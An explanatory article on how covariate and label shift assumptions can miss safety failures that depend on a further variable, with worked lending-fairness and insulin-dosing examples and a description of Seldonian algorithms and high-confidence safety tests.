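# Distribution shift when safety depends on variables beyond inputs and labels

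## What are covariate shift, label shift and a safety specification?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to train and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. In supervised learning, a model θ takes an input X, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and predicts a label Y, such as "pedestrian" or "has the disease". Developers use past cases to estimate how often the model is wrong. The estimate holds for future cases only if they resemble the past ones, so a model can pass a test before release and fail the same test afterwards. Tests can cover more than accuracy. A hospital may also care how often patients come to harm, and a lender may have to show that its mistakes do not fall mainly on women.

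A joint distribution assigns a probability to every pair (x, y) of an input x and a label y. P is the training distribution, which the developers' data come from, and Q is the deployment distribution, which the cases in use come from. *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (Giguere, 2021), a doctoral dissertation on learning algorithms with safety guarantees, gives the broadest definition of distribution shift, which is that at least one pair (x, y) has a different probability in deployment than in training.

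Nobody can learn reliably under a definition that broad. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case, a classifier of cats and dogs for which the pictures stay exactly as they were while every label flips. A developer who sees only the new pictures, without labels, has no way to tell that anything has happened. Researchers therefore assume that some part of the joint distribution stays put. They can split it in two ways:

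P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(Y | X) is the distribution of labels among cases with a particular input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students have learned, names each kind of shift after the factor that changes.

Under **covariate shift** the inputs change and the labels given the inputs do not ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable):

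Q(X) ≠ P(X), while Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Brightness and contrast change, but any given image is as likely as before to contain a pedestrian.

**Label shift** is the reverse. The labels change in frequency, and the inputs that go with each label look the same as before:

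Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), while Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y)

The usual example of label shift is a disease that becomes more common. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, took their motivation from medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. In an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before. A cough then becomes stronger evidence of the disease, so P(Y | X) has changed and covariate shift is the wrong assumption. The textbook chapter's rule of thumb is to assume covariate shift when X causes Y and label shift when Y causes X.

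**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X). For example, if the diagnostic criteria for a mental illness change, the same patient record may need a different label. Developers can do little about a large concept shift except collect new labels and retrain.

Researchers still use these terms but disagree about how much they cover. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, sorts shifts into covariate, label and concept shift, while *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses only covariate and concept shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) calls covariate and label shift arguably the most popular assumptions, but notes the criticism that neither alone is sufficient for common tasks. It studies a combination in which one shift follows the other, as when a disease spreads and the clinic then changes which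 patients it sees. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies shifts by cause, as selection bias, spurious correlation or label shift. Its formula for individual selection bias is the same as the one for covariate shift. The paper adds a symbol for the group a case belongs to, but the definitions of covariate, label and concept shift use only X and Y.

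### Correcting an error rate

Either assumption lets developers work out a deployment error rate from training data. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) writes an error rate as the expected value, or average over the whole distribution, of an indicator that equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Developers can turn an average over the training distribution P into an average over the deployment distribution Q by multiplying each training example's indicator by its importance weight, Q(X, Y)/P(X, Y), so an example that is three times as common in deployment as in training counts three times.

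Computing that ratio directly would require labelled deployment data, which developers seldom have. The assumptions remove the need. Under covariate shift the factor for labels given inputs is the same above and below the line, and it cancels:

Q(X, Y) / P(X, Y) = [Q(X) · Q(Y | X)] / [P(X) · P(Y | X)] = Q(X) / P(X)

Under label shift the other factor cancels, which leaves Q(Y)/P(Y).

In an example with invented numbers, the camera's developers hold 1,000 labelled images, 900 from daytime and 100 from night. The model errs on 18 of the daytime images (2%) and 20 of the night images (20%), so its overall error rate is 3.8%. In deployment, 60% of images will be from night. If only this mix changes, and the images within each group look like the earlier ones, each daytime image gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, about 0.44, and each night image gets a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6. The 18 daytime errors then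 count as 8 and the 20 night errors as 120. The corrected error rate is 128 in 1,000, or 12.8%, more than three times the unweighted rate.

Here the developers knew the deployment mix, but more often developers must estimate the weights. For covariate shift, they can do so from unlabelled deployment inputs. The textbook chapter describes one method, in which developers take equal numbers of training and deployment inputs and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If that classifier gives an image odds of six to one of coming from deployment, the image gets a weight of 6.

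Label shift calls for a different trick, since the weights depend on how common each label is in deployment and nobody has seen those labels. Lipton and colleagues recover the frequencies from the model's own predictions. Suppose that a diagnostic model raises an alarm for 90% of sick patients and 4% of healthy ones, and that 5% of the patients in the training data were sick. In deployment it raises an alarm for 21.2% of patients. Label shift keeps the rates of 90% and 4% fixed, so the share q of sick patients must satisfy

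0.90 · q + 0.04 · (1 − q) = 0.212

which gives q = 0.20. The disease has become four times as common. Each sick patient in the training data gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 and each healthy one a weight of 0.80/0.95, about 0.84, and the estimated error rate rises from 4.3% to 5.2%. The model need not be accurate for this to work. Lipton and colleagues require only that its confusion matrix, the table of how often it predicts each label for each true label, be invertible. With two labels this means that the model must raise alarms at different rates for the sick and the healthy.

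Importance weighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case that can occur in deployment must have had some chance of occurring in training. Where P(X) is zero and Q(X) is not, the weight is infinite. The textbook chapter describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease found mostly in older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but by age, hormone levels and diet as much as by disease, and the chapter concludes that conventional methods were unlikely to correct the problem. The same problem can arise under label shift, which Hodge and colleagues illustrate with a class that first appears after training. P(Y) is zero for such a class, so the training data contain no examples of it to reweight.

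Thin overlap is also a problem. If only 5 of the 1,000 camera images came from the night, each would have a weight of 0.6/0.005 = 120, and one more night error would move the estimate by 12 percentage points. *Stratified Learning* (2021) reviews earlier findings that weighting can reduce bias but greatly increase variance, and that predictions become unreliable when weights are large. Researchers are still working on this problem. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that the developer knows them exactly.

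### Writing down a safety requirement

Many safety requirements refer to something besides X and Y. A safety variable, Z, is any such further variable.

Suppose a lender uses a model to flag applicants who are likely to default. The label Y is 1 for an applicant who would default and 0 for one who would repay, and θ(X) is 1 when the model flags the applicant. A false positive is a flagged applicant who would have repaid. The lender wants the false-positive rate for women to be at most 20%, a limit taken from *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022). Sex is the safety variable here, specifically a protected attribute, which is usually written S. The model might never receive it as an input. Giguere and colleagues point out that some laws forbid using race or sex in hiring decisions, but anyone checking a model for bias needs to know them.

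The second example, from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), is a simulated bolus calculator, a program that calculates how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycemia, dangerously low blood sugar that can lead to confusion, coma and death. Let Z be 1 if hypoglycemia follows the dosing decision and 0 otherwise. A variable of this kind is a dangerous-event indicator.

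Both requirements fit one formula, a safety specification:

g(θ) = E[H | ξ] − τ

E means the expected value, or average. H is the harm measure to be averaged, the conditioning event ξ selects the cases to average over, and the tolerance τ is the highest average the user will accept. The model is unsafe exactly when g(θ) is positive.

For the lender, the specification is

g(θ) = E[θ(X) | Y = 0, S = female] − 0.20

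The model is unsafe if it flags more than 20% of the women who would repay.

For insulin, with a tolerance of 1% chosen for illustration, it is

g(θ) = E[Z | the model recommended a dose] − 0.01

Among meals for which the model recommended insulin, the formula takes the share that were followed by dangerously low blood sugar and subtracts 1%. Giguere writes the insulin requirement as an unconditional average over all patients, which is the same formula with a ξ that is always true.

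H is a yes-or-no quantity in both cases, so the averages are proportions, but it could also be a severity score. Thomas and colleagues used such a score, with particularly large penalties for hypoglycemia, and compared the new dosing policy with the old one instead of setting a fixed τ. In a UMass Amherst news release, Thomas phrased the instruction as "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia." A user can write a rule like this without knowing statistics because, as Thomas and colleagues stress, the user only needs to be able to recognize the bad outcome in a record of what happened.

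A single E[H | ξ] cannot express every definition of safety. For example, the 80% rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, requires the rate of favourable decisions for any group to be at least 80% of the rate for any other, which is a comparison between two averages. Giguere and colleagues extend their method to such definitions but use the simple form to explain how it works. Developers can only estimate g(θ) from a finite sample, so an algorithm can guarantee a safe model with high probability but not with certainty.

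A safety specification and an error rate can rank the same two models in opposite order. Imagine that the lender tests two models on 1,000 past applicants:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women who would repay, flagged (of 150) | 45 | 24 |
| Men who would repay, flagged (of 600) | 30 | 66 |
| Defaulters missed (of 250) | 25 | 60 |
| All errors (of 1,000) | 100 | 150 |
| Error rate | 10% | 15% |
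| False-positive rate for women | 30% | 16% |
| g(θ) | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Model A is unsafe, and Model B is safe even though it makes 50% more errors. The error rate is an average over all 1,000 applicants, but g(θ) depends on only 150 of them, so a model can do badly on those 150 while doing well overall.

The insulin example also changes the quantity being averaged. Let the label Y be the dose that a specialist would have ordered, and count a prediction as correct if it comes within one unit. The model is correct for 950 of 1,000 meals, so its accuracy is 95%. It recommends insulin for 800 of those meals, and a dangerous low follows 20 of them, or 2.5%, so g(θ) is +0.015 and the model is unsafe. Perhaps 8 of the 20 lows came after doses that matched the specialist's, because the patient went for a run or left half the meal. Those 8 cases count as correct predictions when measuring accuracy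 but as harms when measuring safety. The inputs and labels determine whether a prediction was correct, so the weights from the camera and disease examples can correct the accuracy figure after a shift. But the inputs and labels do not determine whether a low followed, and neither covariate shift nor label shift restricts how the chance of a low may change for the same input and label.

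## Why can a model become unsafe while inputs and labels stay the same?

Adding the safety variable to the joint distribution adds a factor:

P(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y) · P(Z | X, Y)

The joint distribution of inputs, labels and the safety variable can be split into two factors. The first is how often each combination of input and label occurs. The second is the distribution of the safety variable among cases with the same input and label, for example the share of women among applicants who have the same credit record and would all repay. Covariate shift keeps P(Y | X) fixed and label shift keeps P(X | Y) fixed. Both conditions restrict only the first factor, so the second can change by any amount without violating either.

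An error rate depends only on the first factor, but a safety specification usually depends on both.

A quantity is **identified** if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. It is not identified if two possible worlds agree on all the data and satisfy all the assumptions but give it different values. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) applies this reasoning to labels. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after deployment, a developer who sees only the new inputs will estimate that performance has not changed. But the new labels could be anything, so the estimate could be arbitrarily wrong. The same reasoning applies to Z. Even a developer who has labelled deployment data and knows Q(X, Y) exactly may not know g(θ).

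### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose the lender's model uses a single input, whether an applicant has been in their job for less than a year, and flags everyone who has. Of 1,000 applicants who would repay, 200 are women. The model flags 100 of the 1,000, all of them false positives. The limit on the false-positive rate for women is still 20%.

| Applicants who would repay | Training | Deployment |
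|---|---|---|
| Women, flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Women, not flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Men, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Men, not flagged | 720 | 760 |
| All flagged | 100 | 100 |
| False-positive rate for women | 10% | 30% |
| g(θ) | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Perhaps a local hospital hired many nurses, most of them women, while building firms that had mostly hired men stopped recruiting. The number of applicants in new jobs stayed the same, and so did the number of them who would repay. If the number of defaulters in new and old jobs also stayed the same, Q(X, Y) equals P(X, Y).

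Both standard assumptions hold in this case, because the definitions in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* require only that the relevant conditional distribution stay the same, and neither X nor Y has changed. Every importance weight is 1, so the corrected false-positive rate for women stays at 10%. The lender calculates g(θ) = −0.10 and concludes that the model is safe, but the true value is +0.10.

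Only women's share of the flagged repayers has changed, from 20% to 60%. More data on inputs and labels would not help detect this, because their distribution is the same. The model's accuracy is also unchanged. Counting the women among applicants who repay would not help either, because there are 200 in both columns. With 100 applicants flagged, anywhere from none to 100 of these women could be flagged, so the percentage of them flagged could be anything from 0% to 50% without any change in P(X, Y).

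The full importance weight shows what the correction left out:

Q(X, Y, Z) / P(X, Y, Z) = [Q(X, Y) / P(X, Y)] · [Q(Z | X, Y) / P(Z | X, Y)]

The standard methods estimate the first ratio and implicitly assume that the second equals 1. In the example, the second ratio is 0.60/0.20 = 3 for flagged women who would repay and (140/900)/(180/900), about 0.78, for unflagged women who would repay. With these weights, the 20 flagged women count as 60 and the other 180 count as 140, which gives the correct rate of 30%. Importance weighting can therefore handle this shift, but only if the lender knows Q(Z | X, Y), which neither covariate shift nor label shift provides.

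In the insulin example, the same problem can arise without groups. Suppose patients become more active over the summer, and the calculator has no input for activity. The meals and blood-sugar readings could keep the same distribution, and a specialist could order the same doses, while episodes of dangerously low blood sugar became twice as common. All the weights would again be 1.

In Giguere's general statement of the problem, an algorithm may ensure that g(θ) is at most zero with probability at least 1 − δ on the training distribution, where δ is the risk of failure that the user accepts. The same guarantee may not hold for the value of g in deployment.

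### Treating Z as another input

An obvious approach is to add Z to the inputs. Covariate shift then means that Q(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X, Z), and the importance weights become Q(X, Z)/P(X, Z).

Reweighting can work. Suppose that women and men with the same time in their job repay at the same rate, both in training and in deployment. If the share of women among applicants in new jobs rises from 20% to 60%, it rises by the same amount among those in new jobs who would repay. Women in new jobs then get a weight of 3, other women get a weight of about 0.78, and the corrected false-positive rate is 30%. To find the weights, the lender needs to know the sex and job history of its new applicants, but it does not have to wait to see who repays.

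The method depends on two conditions: the lender must record Z in both settings, and P(Y | X, Z) must be stable. The second condition does not follow from a stable P(Y | X). Consider a version of the example with 1,200 applicants, including 200 who would default, in which the women are as follows:

| Women | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| In a new job, would repay | 20 | 60 |
| In a new job, would default | 20 | 20 |
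| Longer in their job, would repay | 180 | 140 |
| Longer in their job, would default | 20 | 60 |

The numbers for men change in the opposite direction, so P(X, Y) stays the same. There are now twice as many women in new jobs (80 instead of 40), so each gets a weight of 2. There are still 200 other women, so each gets a weight of 1. The corrected false-positive rate is 40/(40 + 180), or about 18%, which is within the limit. The true rate is 60/200, or 30%. Adding sex to the inputs moves the estimate in the right direction, but the lender would still approve an unsafe model because the weights don't account for the rise in the repayment rate for women in new jobs from 50% to 75%.

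It is also hard to check in advance whether P(Y | X, Z) is stable. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) proposes a method for shifts that include changes in group proportions, as when a model moves from an urban hospital to a rural one. The paper acknowledges that most of its assumptions cannot be tested without labelled data from the new setting, so developers must rely on background knowledge about which shifts are plausible. The exceptions are the assumptions for demographic parity, a fairness requirement that compares how often each group receives a favourable decision and so does not involve the true labels.

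The ordinary weights are enough when Z is a fixed function of X and Y. For example, if the requirement concerns applicants over 60 and the input includes date of birth, then X determines Z. The ratio Q(Z | X, Y)/P(Z | X, Y) is 1 for every applicant, and nobody has to record Z separately. But the function must be exact and stay the same. A postcode that usually indicates an applicant's race is not enough, because people move and the link between postcode and race can change.

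If nobody records Z in deployment, developers cannot calculate Q(X, Z), and at best they can put bounds on g(θ) under further assumptions.

A lender that may not legally base decisions on sex can still use sex as Z in an audit, provided that the law lets it collect the information. The weights depend on sex, but the model does not need it as an input. In what Giguere calls safety-augmented classification, the model predicts the label from the features alone, while g may also use a safety attribute. If the law also forbids collecting the information, the lender has no record of Z.

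The reply is weakest when Z occurs after the model acts. When the calculator recommends a dose, nobody knows whether a dangerous low will follow the meal, so Z cannot be an input to the prediction. Developers could try to use Z in the weights once deployment records come in, but to calculate Q(X, Z) they would need to know how often lows follow each kind of meal in deployment, and the specification is an average of those frequencies. By then, patients would already have had the lows, and developers could calculate g(θ) directly without the weights.

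### When demographic shift is a kind of covariate shift

Under demographic shift, the proportions of the groups defined by a variable T change while the distribution within each group stays the same. T can be the protected attribute S or another variable, such as the region where an applicant lives. Giguere and colleagues show in an appendix that demographic shift reduces to covariate shift if the label is independent of T given the features and S.

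To see why, split the deployment distribution of labels by group:

Q(Y | X, S) = Σₜ P(Y | X, S, T = t) · Q(T = t | X, S)

The sum runs over the groups t. The first factor in each term is a probability under P, not Q, because demographic shift changes nothing within a group. If Y is independent of T given X and S, that factor is the same for every group and equals P(Y | X, S). The remaining probabilities add to 1, so Q(Y | X, S) = P(Y | X, S), which is covariate shift with (X, S) as the input.

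If T and S are the same variable, the independence condition always holds, because S already determines the group. So if a lender is worried only that the proportion of women will change, with nothing else changing among the women or among the men, it can treat sex as an input and use the methods for covariate shift.

If T and S differ, the condition may fail. Suppose that among women with a certain credit record, 10% default in the north and 30% in the south. In training, 80% of these women live in the north, so 14% default overall. In deployment, only 20% live in the north, so 26% default. This is a demographic shift because nothing has changed within either region, but P(Y | X, S) has nearly doubled. Developers then need either methods designed for demographic shift or weights that include the region.

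In the original 1,000-applicant example, the women hold different kinds of jobs after the shift, but they still make up 20% of repayers, so this is not a demographic shift by sex. Like the ordinary weights, reweighting by the proportion of women would not correct the false-positive rate.

### Different definitions once Z is present

The names for shifts become ambiguous once there is a third variable, so a reader has to check a paper's definitions to know whether its guarantee covers a case like this.

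*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the ordinary definition of covariate shift. It looks for a model that satisfies fairness requirements on unlabelled deployment data and performs well in the worst case.

By contrast, the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines covariate, label and demographic shift as changes in the marginal distribution (the distribution of one variable on its own) of X, Y and Z respectively. These definitions do not require anything to stay the same. The survey says that under covariate shift a model's assumptions about the relationship between X and Y may stop holding, whereas the ordinary definition keeps that relationship fixed. Among the 1,000 applicants who would repay, none of the three marginal distributions changes, so none of the three names applies. The survey also discusses dependence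 shift, a change in the conditional distribution involving Y and Z, but the change in the example is in how sex relates to the *input*.

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) defines label shift more strictly than usual. Its definition requires P(X | Y, A) to stay the same, where A is the sensitive attribute, so the inputs must keep the same distribution within each combination of label and group. The 1,000-applicant example satisfies the usual definition but violates this one, because the share of women repayers who are in new jobs triples. The false-positive rate for women depends only on the inputs of women who would repay, so it cannot change under the stricter definition but can rise from 10% to 30% under the usual one. A guarantee of fairness under label shift can therefore mean different things in different papers.

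A third approach defines shifts with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) considers a graph in which the attribute affects the features and the label, and the features also affect the label. It separates exclusive shifts, such as a covariate shift alone, from compound shifts, in which several occur together. For an exclusive covariate shift in this graph, it finds that developers can obtain fairness and robustness guarantees independently. Its authors knew of no method with a formal fairness guarantee for an exclusive label shift, and they expected a compound shift to leave only insufficient or trivial predictors.

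### Do richer models of change in X and Y help?

Researchers have proposed assumptions less restrictive than covariate shift and label shift, but these do not solve the lender's problem. They let developers estimate accuracy under a wider range of shifts by allowing more changes in P(X, Y), whereas the lender's problem arises when P(X, Y) does not change at all.

**Sparse joint shift**, which Chen and colleagues introduced, lets the labels and a few of the features change together. Their example is a data scientist who predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others. The relationship between state and leaving has changed, so this need not be either covariate shift or label shift. But among customers in the same state who make the same choice, the other features look the same as before. Formally, if I is the set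 of features that shift,

Q(other features | features in I, Y) = P(other features | features in I, Y)

The set I may contain at most m of the d features. Setting m = 0 gives label shift, and setting m = d allows any change in X and Y.

Under this assumption, the deployment distribution can be identified if the stable features differ enough between labels. More precisely, even after the developer sets aside any other m features that might have shifted, the distributions of the remaining features for the different labels must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Chen and colleagues show that this condition is necessary, and that it can fail when more than half of the features are allowed to shift, because there may then be no features left to compare. Their method, SEES, looks for weights that depend on Y and at most m features and make the training inputs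 resemble the unlabelled deployment inputs. On real data sets with natural shifts, SEES reduced the error in estimating performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

For the 1,000 applicants, weights of 1 already match the inputs perfectly. If time in the job is the only feature, SEES has nothing to correct. An estimate that accuracy has not changed would be right, but it would contain no information about the women's false-positive rate.

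The lender could add sex to the features, as long as it also records the sex of new applicants (the illustration in Chen and colleagues' paper has a column for sex). But both features would then have to be in I. Among repayers, the share of women who are in new jobs changes, so sex cannot be the only shifted feature. The share of new-job applicants who are women also changes, so time in the job cannot be the only one either. Since the lender has no other features, the assumption would rule nothing out. The lender would need further features that stay the same given sex, time in the job and repayment, and that also differ enough between people who repay and people who default. A lender with long credit records might well have such features, but it would be relying on another assumption about how Z relates to X and Y.

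**Factorizable joint shift** is the combination of label shift and covariate shift, one after the other, studied in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*. Under it, the importance weight is a product of a function of the input and a function of the label:

Q(X, Y) / P(X, Y) = a(X) · b(Y)

This covers more cases than either shift alone, but unlabelled deployment inputs do not identify it. Take any positive function b, and set

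a(x) = [Q(x) / P(x)] / E[b(Y) | X = x]

with the average taken over the training distribution. The resulting weights reproduce the deployment inputs exactly, whatever b was. If a clinic sees more patients with coughs, the disease may have become more common, or the clinic may simply be attracting more people who cough. Each explanation corresponds to a different b, and the inputs cannot show which is right. The paper therefore also considers what developers can do if they know the overall distribution of labels in deployment as well as that of inputs.

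Neither version includes a safety variable. The paper assumes that the features contain all the information available for prediction, so it represents each case as a pair (x, y). This is reasonable for studying prediction, but it makes a woman and a man with the same credit record who both repay the same case. The false-positive rate for women is then undefined unless x and y reveal who is a woman. Applying the weight a(X)·b(Y) to data that do record sex would again require assuming that P(Z | X, Y) stays the same.

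**General error bounds** put an upper limit on how much the error rate can rise by measuring how much each part of the distribution has changed, without assuming that any part stays fixed. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) starts from a 2019 bound for binary classification. In that bound, the deployment error is at most the training error, plus a measure of the change in inputs, plus the average difference between the old and new labels for the same input. The last term is undetermined when some deployment inputs never occurred in training. For example, if training included no pictures taken at night, the training distribution does not determine how people would have labelled one, so the average difference can take any value.

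Chen and Xia get around this by comparing labels for inputs that are similar instead of identical. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move the training inputs onto the deployment inputs when the cost depends on the distance. The cost is their measure of covariate shift, S_cov. The plan also pairs each training input with deployment inputs, mostly nearby ones, and the average difference between the label distributions in these pairs is their measure of concept shift, S_cpt. (An added entropy term ensures that there is only one best plan.) The bound then has the form

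deployment error ≤ training error + c₁ · S_cov + c₂ · S_cpt

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how sharply the model's output can change with its input, and on how sharply the loss can change with the output and the label. Developers can estimate both shifts from labelled samples. The bound applies to both regression and classification, even when identical inputs have different labels.

In the 1,000-applicant example, both measures of shift are zero if the entropy term is switched off. The bound then correctly implies that the deployment error is no higher than the training error, but g(θ) has risen by 0.20. The bound concerns the average of a loss that depends on Y and the model's output, not on sex. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, the 2026 version of the work, notes that random labels allow for latent confounders, which are unmeasured variables that affect the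 data. Such a variable can influence Y, but P(Y | X) averages over its values, while a safety specification may depend on a particular value.

The bound allows very general labels, so a developer could try treating the pair (Y, Z) as the label and choosing a loss that measures harm. A change in P(Z | X, Y) would then count as concept shift. But the bound covers an average over all cases, so a requirement about women who would repay would need separate bounds for the number of such women and the number of them that the model flags. Estimating the concept shift would also require deployment records of inputs, labels and Z together, and the developer could use those same records to estimate g(θ) directly.

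## What must a learning algorithm guarantee when safety is conditioned on an extra variable?

Because developers can only estimate g(θ) from a sample, a learning algorithm can promise safety only with high probability, even if nothing changes after deployment. Thomas and colleagues build this promise into the learning problem:

minimise the expected loss of a(D), subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

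Here D is the whole training set, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the model it produces from D. The user chooses g and the acceptable risk of failure, δ. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that satisfies the constraint **Seldonian**, after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

### Why the promise concerns the algorithm

The training set D is the only random quantity in the constraint. If δ = 0.05 and the lender ran the algorithm on many training sets from the same distribution, at most about 5% of the runs would produce an unsafe model. Once a run has finished, the probability that its model is safe is either 0 or 1, and the lender doesn't know which.

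If an algorithm tests each model for safety at 95% confidence and returns the most accurate one that passes, its probability of returning an unsafe model can exceed 5%. Thomas and colleagues show that this probability could be as high as δ times the number of models tested, where δ is the error probability allowed in each test. With δ = 0.05 and twenty models, that bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

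The constraint also does not mean that 95% of the models the lender deploys will be safe. Suppose that every model the training procedure can find flags 21% of the women who would repay, just over the limit of 20%. A valid test lets such a model through at most 5% of the time, so the constraint holds even though every model the lender deploys is unsafe.

In that case, the algorithm should return no model. A Seldonian algorithm may return No Solution Found, and Giguere and colleagues follow the convention that g(No Solution Found) = 0, so this output never counts as a failure. The practical justification is that many users already have a way of making decisions and can keep using it if the algorithm returns no model. That method may itself be unsafe, but the algorithm has not made things worse. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work where someone has to make a decision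 and has nothing to fall back on.

An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would satisfy the constraint but be useless, so researchers also measure how often an algorithm returns a model. No Solution Found can mean that there was too little data or that the user asked for something impossible, and the output does not show which.

### The held-out safety test

Most Seldonian algorithms have the same structure:

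1. Split D into a candidate set and a safety set. Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data in the candidate set and 80% in the safety set for a linear regression, while an example by Giguere splits the data in half.
2. Train one candidate model, θc, on the candidate set.
3. Use the safety set to calculate an upper confidence bound U, a number that is at least as large as g(θc) with probability at least 1 − δ.
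4. Return θc if U ≤ 0. Otherwise, return No Solution Found.

The algorithm returns an unsafe model only if U ≤ 0 while g(θc) > 0. In that case U is below g(θc), which happens with probability at most δ.

If the harm measure H lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a suitable bound:

U = (average of H over the m held-out records in which ξ holds) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) − τ

The square-root term is a margin for sampling error. The inequality holds for any distribution of H, as long as the records are drawn independently from the same distribution.

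The proof holds however step 2 chose the candidate. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) proves the same for an algorithm that learns representations, which are recoded versions of data that other developers can use to train their own models. But a candidate chosen only for accuracy will often fail the test, so designers have the algorithm use the candidate set to predict whether a model will pass. This prediction tends to be optimistic because the search compares many models on the same records, so Luo and colleagues double the width of the confidence interval at this stage. A poor prediction leads to more refusals but does not affect the guarantee.

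The algorithm must not train on the safety set. Suppose the lender trains and tests a model on the same 100 women who would repay. A flexible model could memorise these women and flag none of them, yet flag 30% of other women. The sample average would be 0 and the margin about 12%, so the model would pass a test with a limit of 20%. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply, because it assumes the model was fixed before anyone drew the test records.

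Testing another model after one fails causes a similar problem. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing, and the lender tests 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 64% if the tests are independent. This is why Luo and colleagues do not test another model when their candidate fails. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in systems that choose the most ambitious policy that still looks safe, because this choice favours policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

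A lender can test several candidates if it chooses them before looking at the safety set and divides δ among them. With 20 candidates and 10,000 relevant records, the margin rises only from 0.012 to 0.017.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, using nine entrance exam scores to predict university grades. Three standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. Two versions of their algorithm kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. In a second task, predicting whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, they tested five definitions of fairness with δ = 0.05. Only their algorithms reliably enforced all five, and with enough data they did so without a significant loss of accuracy. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints,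 each produced unfair models under at least one definition. These experiments did not involve a distribution shift.

### What conditioning costs

Only records in which ξ holds count towards m. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 held-out records, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.012 if ξ holds in all of them. If ξ holds in only 1%, 100 records remain and the margin is about 0.12. A model could then flag at most 7 of the 100 women and still pass a test with a limit of 20%.

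Even a group that is not especially small can have too few records for a model to pass. Model B in the lender's earlier comparison flagged 24 of 150 women who would repay, or 16%. If those were held-out records, the margin would be 10 percentage points and the upper bound 26%, so the algorithm would return No Solution Found. At the same rate, the model would need records for about 940 women who would repay to pass. These women make up 15% of applicants, so the lender would need to hold out about 6,250 records.

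Hoeffding's inequality requires a lot of data because it allows for the largest possible variance. Student's t-test uses the variance in the sample instead. It gives Model B an upper bound of about 21%, which still fails, but a sample of about 230 women would be enough for the model to pass. The t-test is exact only if the sample average is normally distributed, which is usually just approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations **quasi-Seldonian** and ask designers to state the assumptions clearly.

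The difference is even clearer when harms are rare. With a tolerance of 1%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 records where ξ holds, even if none of them contains a harmful event. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes requires only 299, because a model with a true harm rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of producing 299 harmless cases in a row. If ξ holds in 1% of records, getting those 299 still requires holding out about 30,000.

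The model can also affect m. If ξ is "the model recommended a dose", a model that rarely recommends insulin leaves few records to test it on.

### Ratios and differences

Some specifications combine several conditional averages. If r_w and r_m are the approval rates for women and men, the 80% rule is

g(θ) = 0.8 − min(r_w / r_m, r_m / r_w)

Equalized odds requires the groups to have similar false-positive rates (FPR) and similar false-negative rates (FNR). With the tolerance of 0.1 that Giguere uses, it becomes

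g(θ) = |FPR_w − FPR_m| + |FNR_w − FNR_m| − 0.1

Giguere's method lets a user type in a formula like these. For each of the k averages in the formula, it calculates a confidence interval with a failure probability of δ/k. The probability that at least one interval misses its average is then at most δ, even if the estimates are correlated. The method combines the intervals using interval arithmetic, which finds the range of results a calculation could give. If u is between a and b, and v is between c and d, then u − v is between a − d and b − c. If all four limits are positive, u/v is between a/d and b/c.

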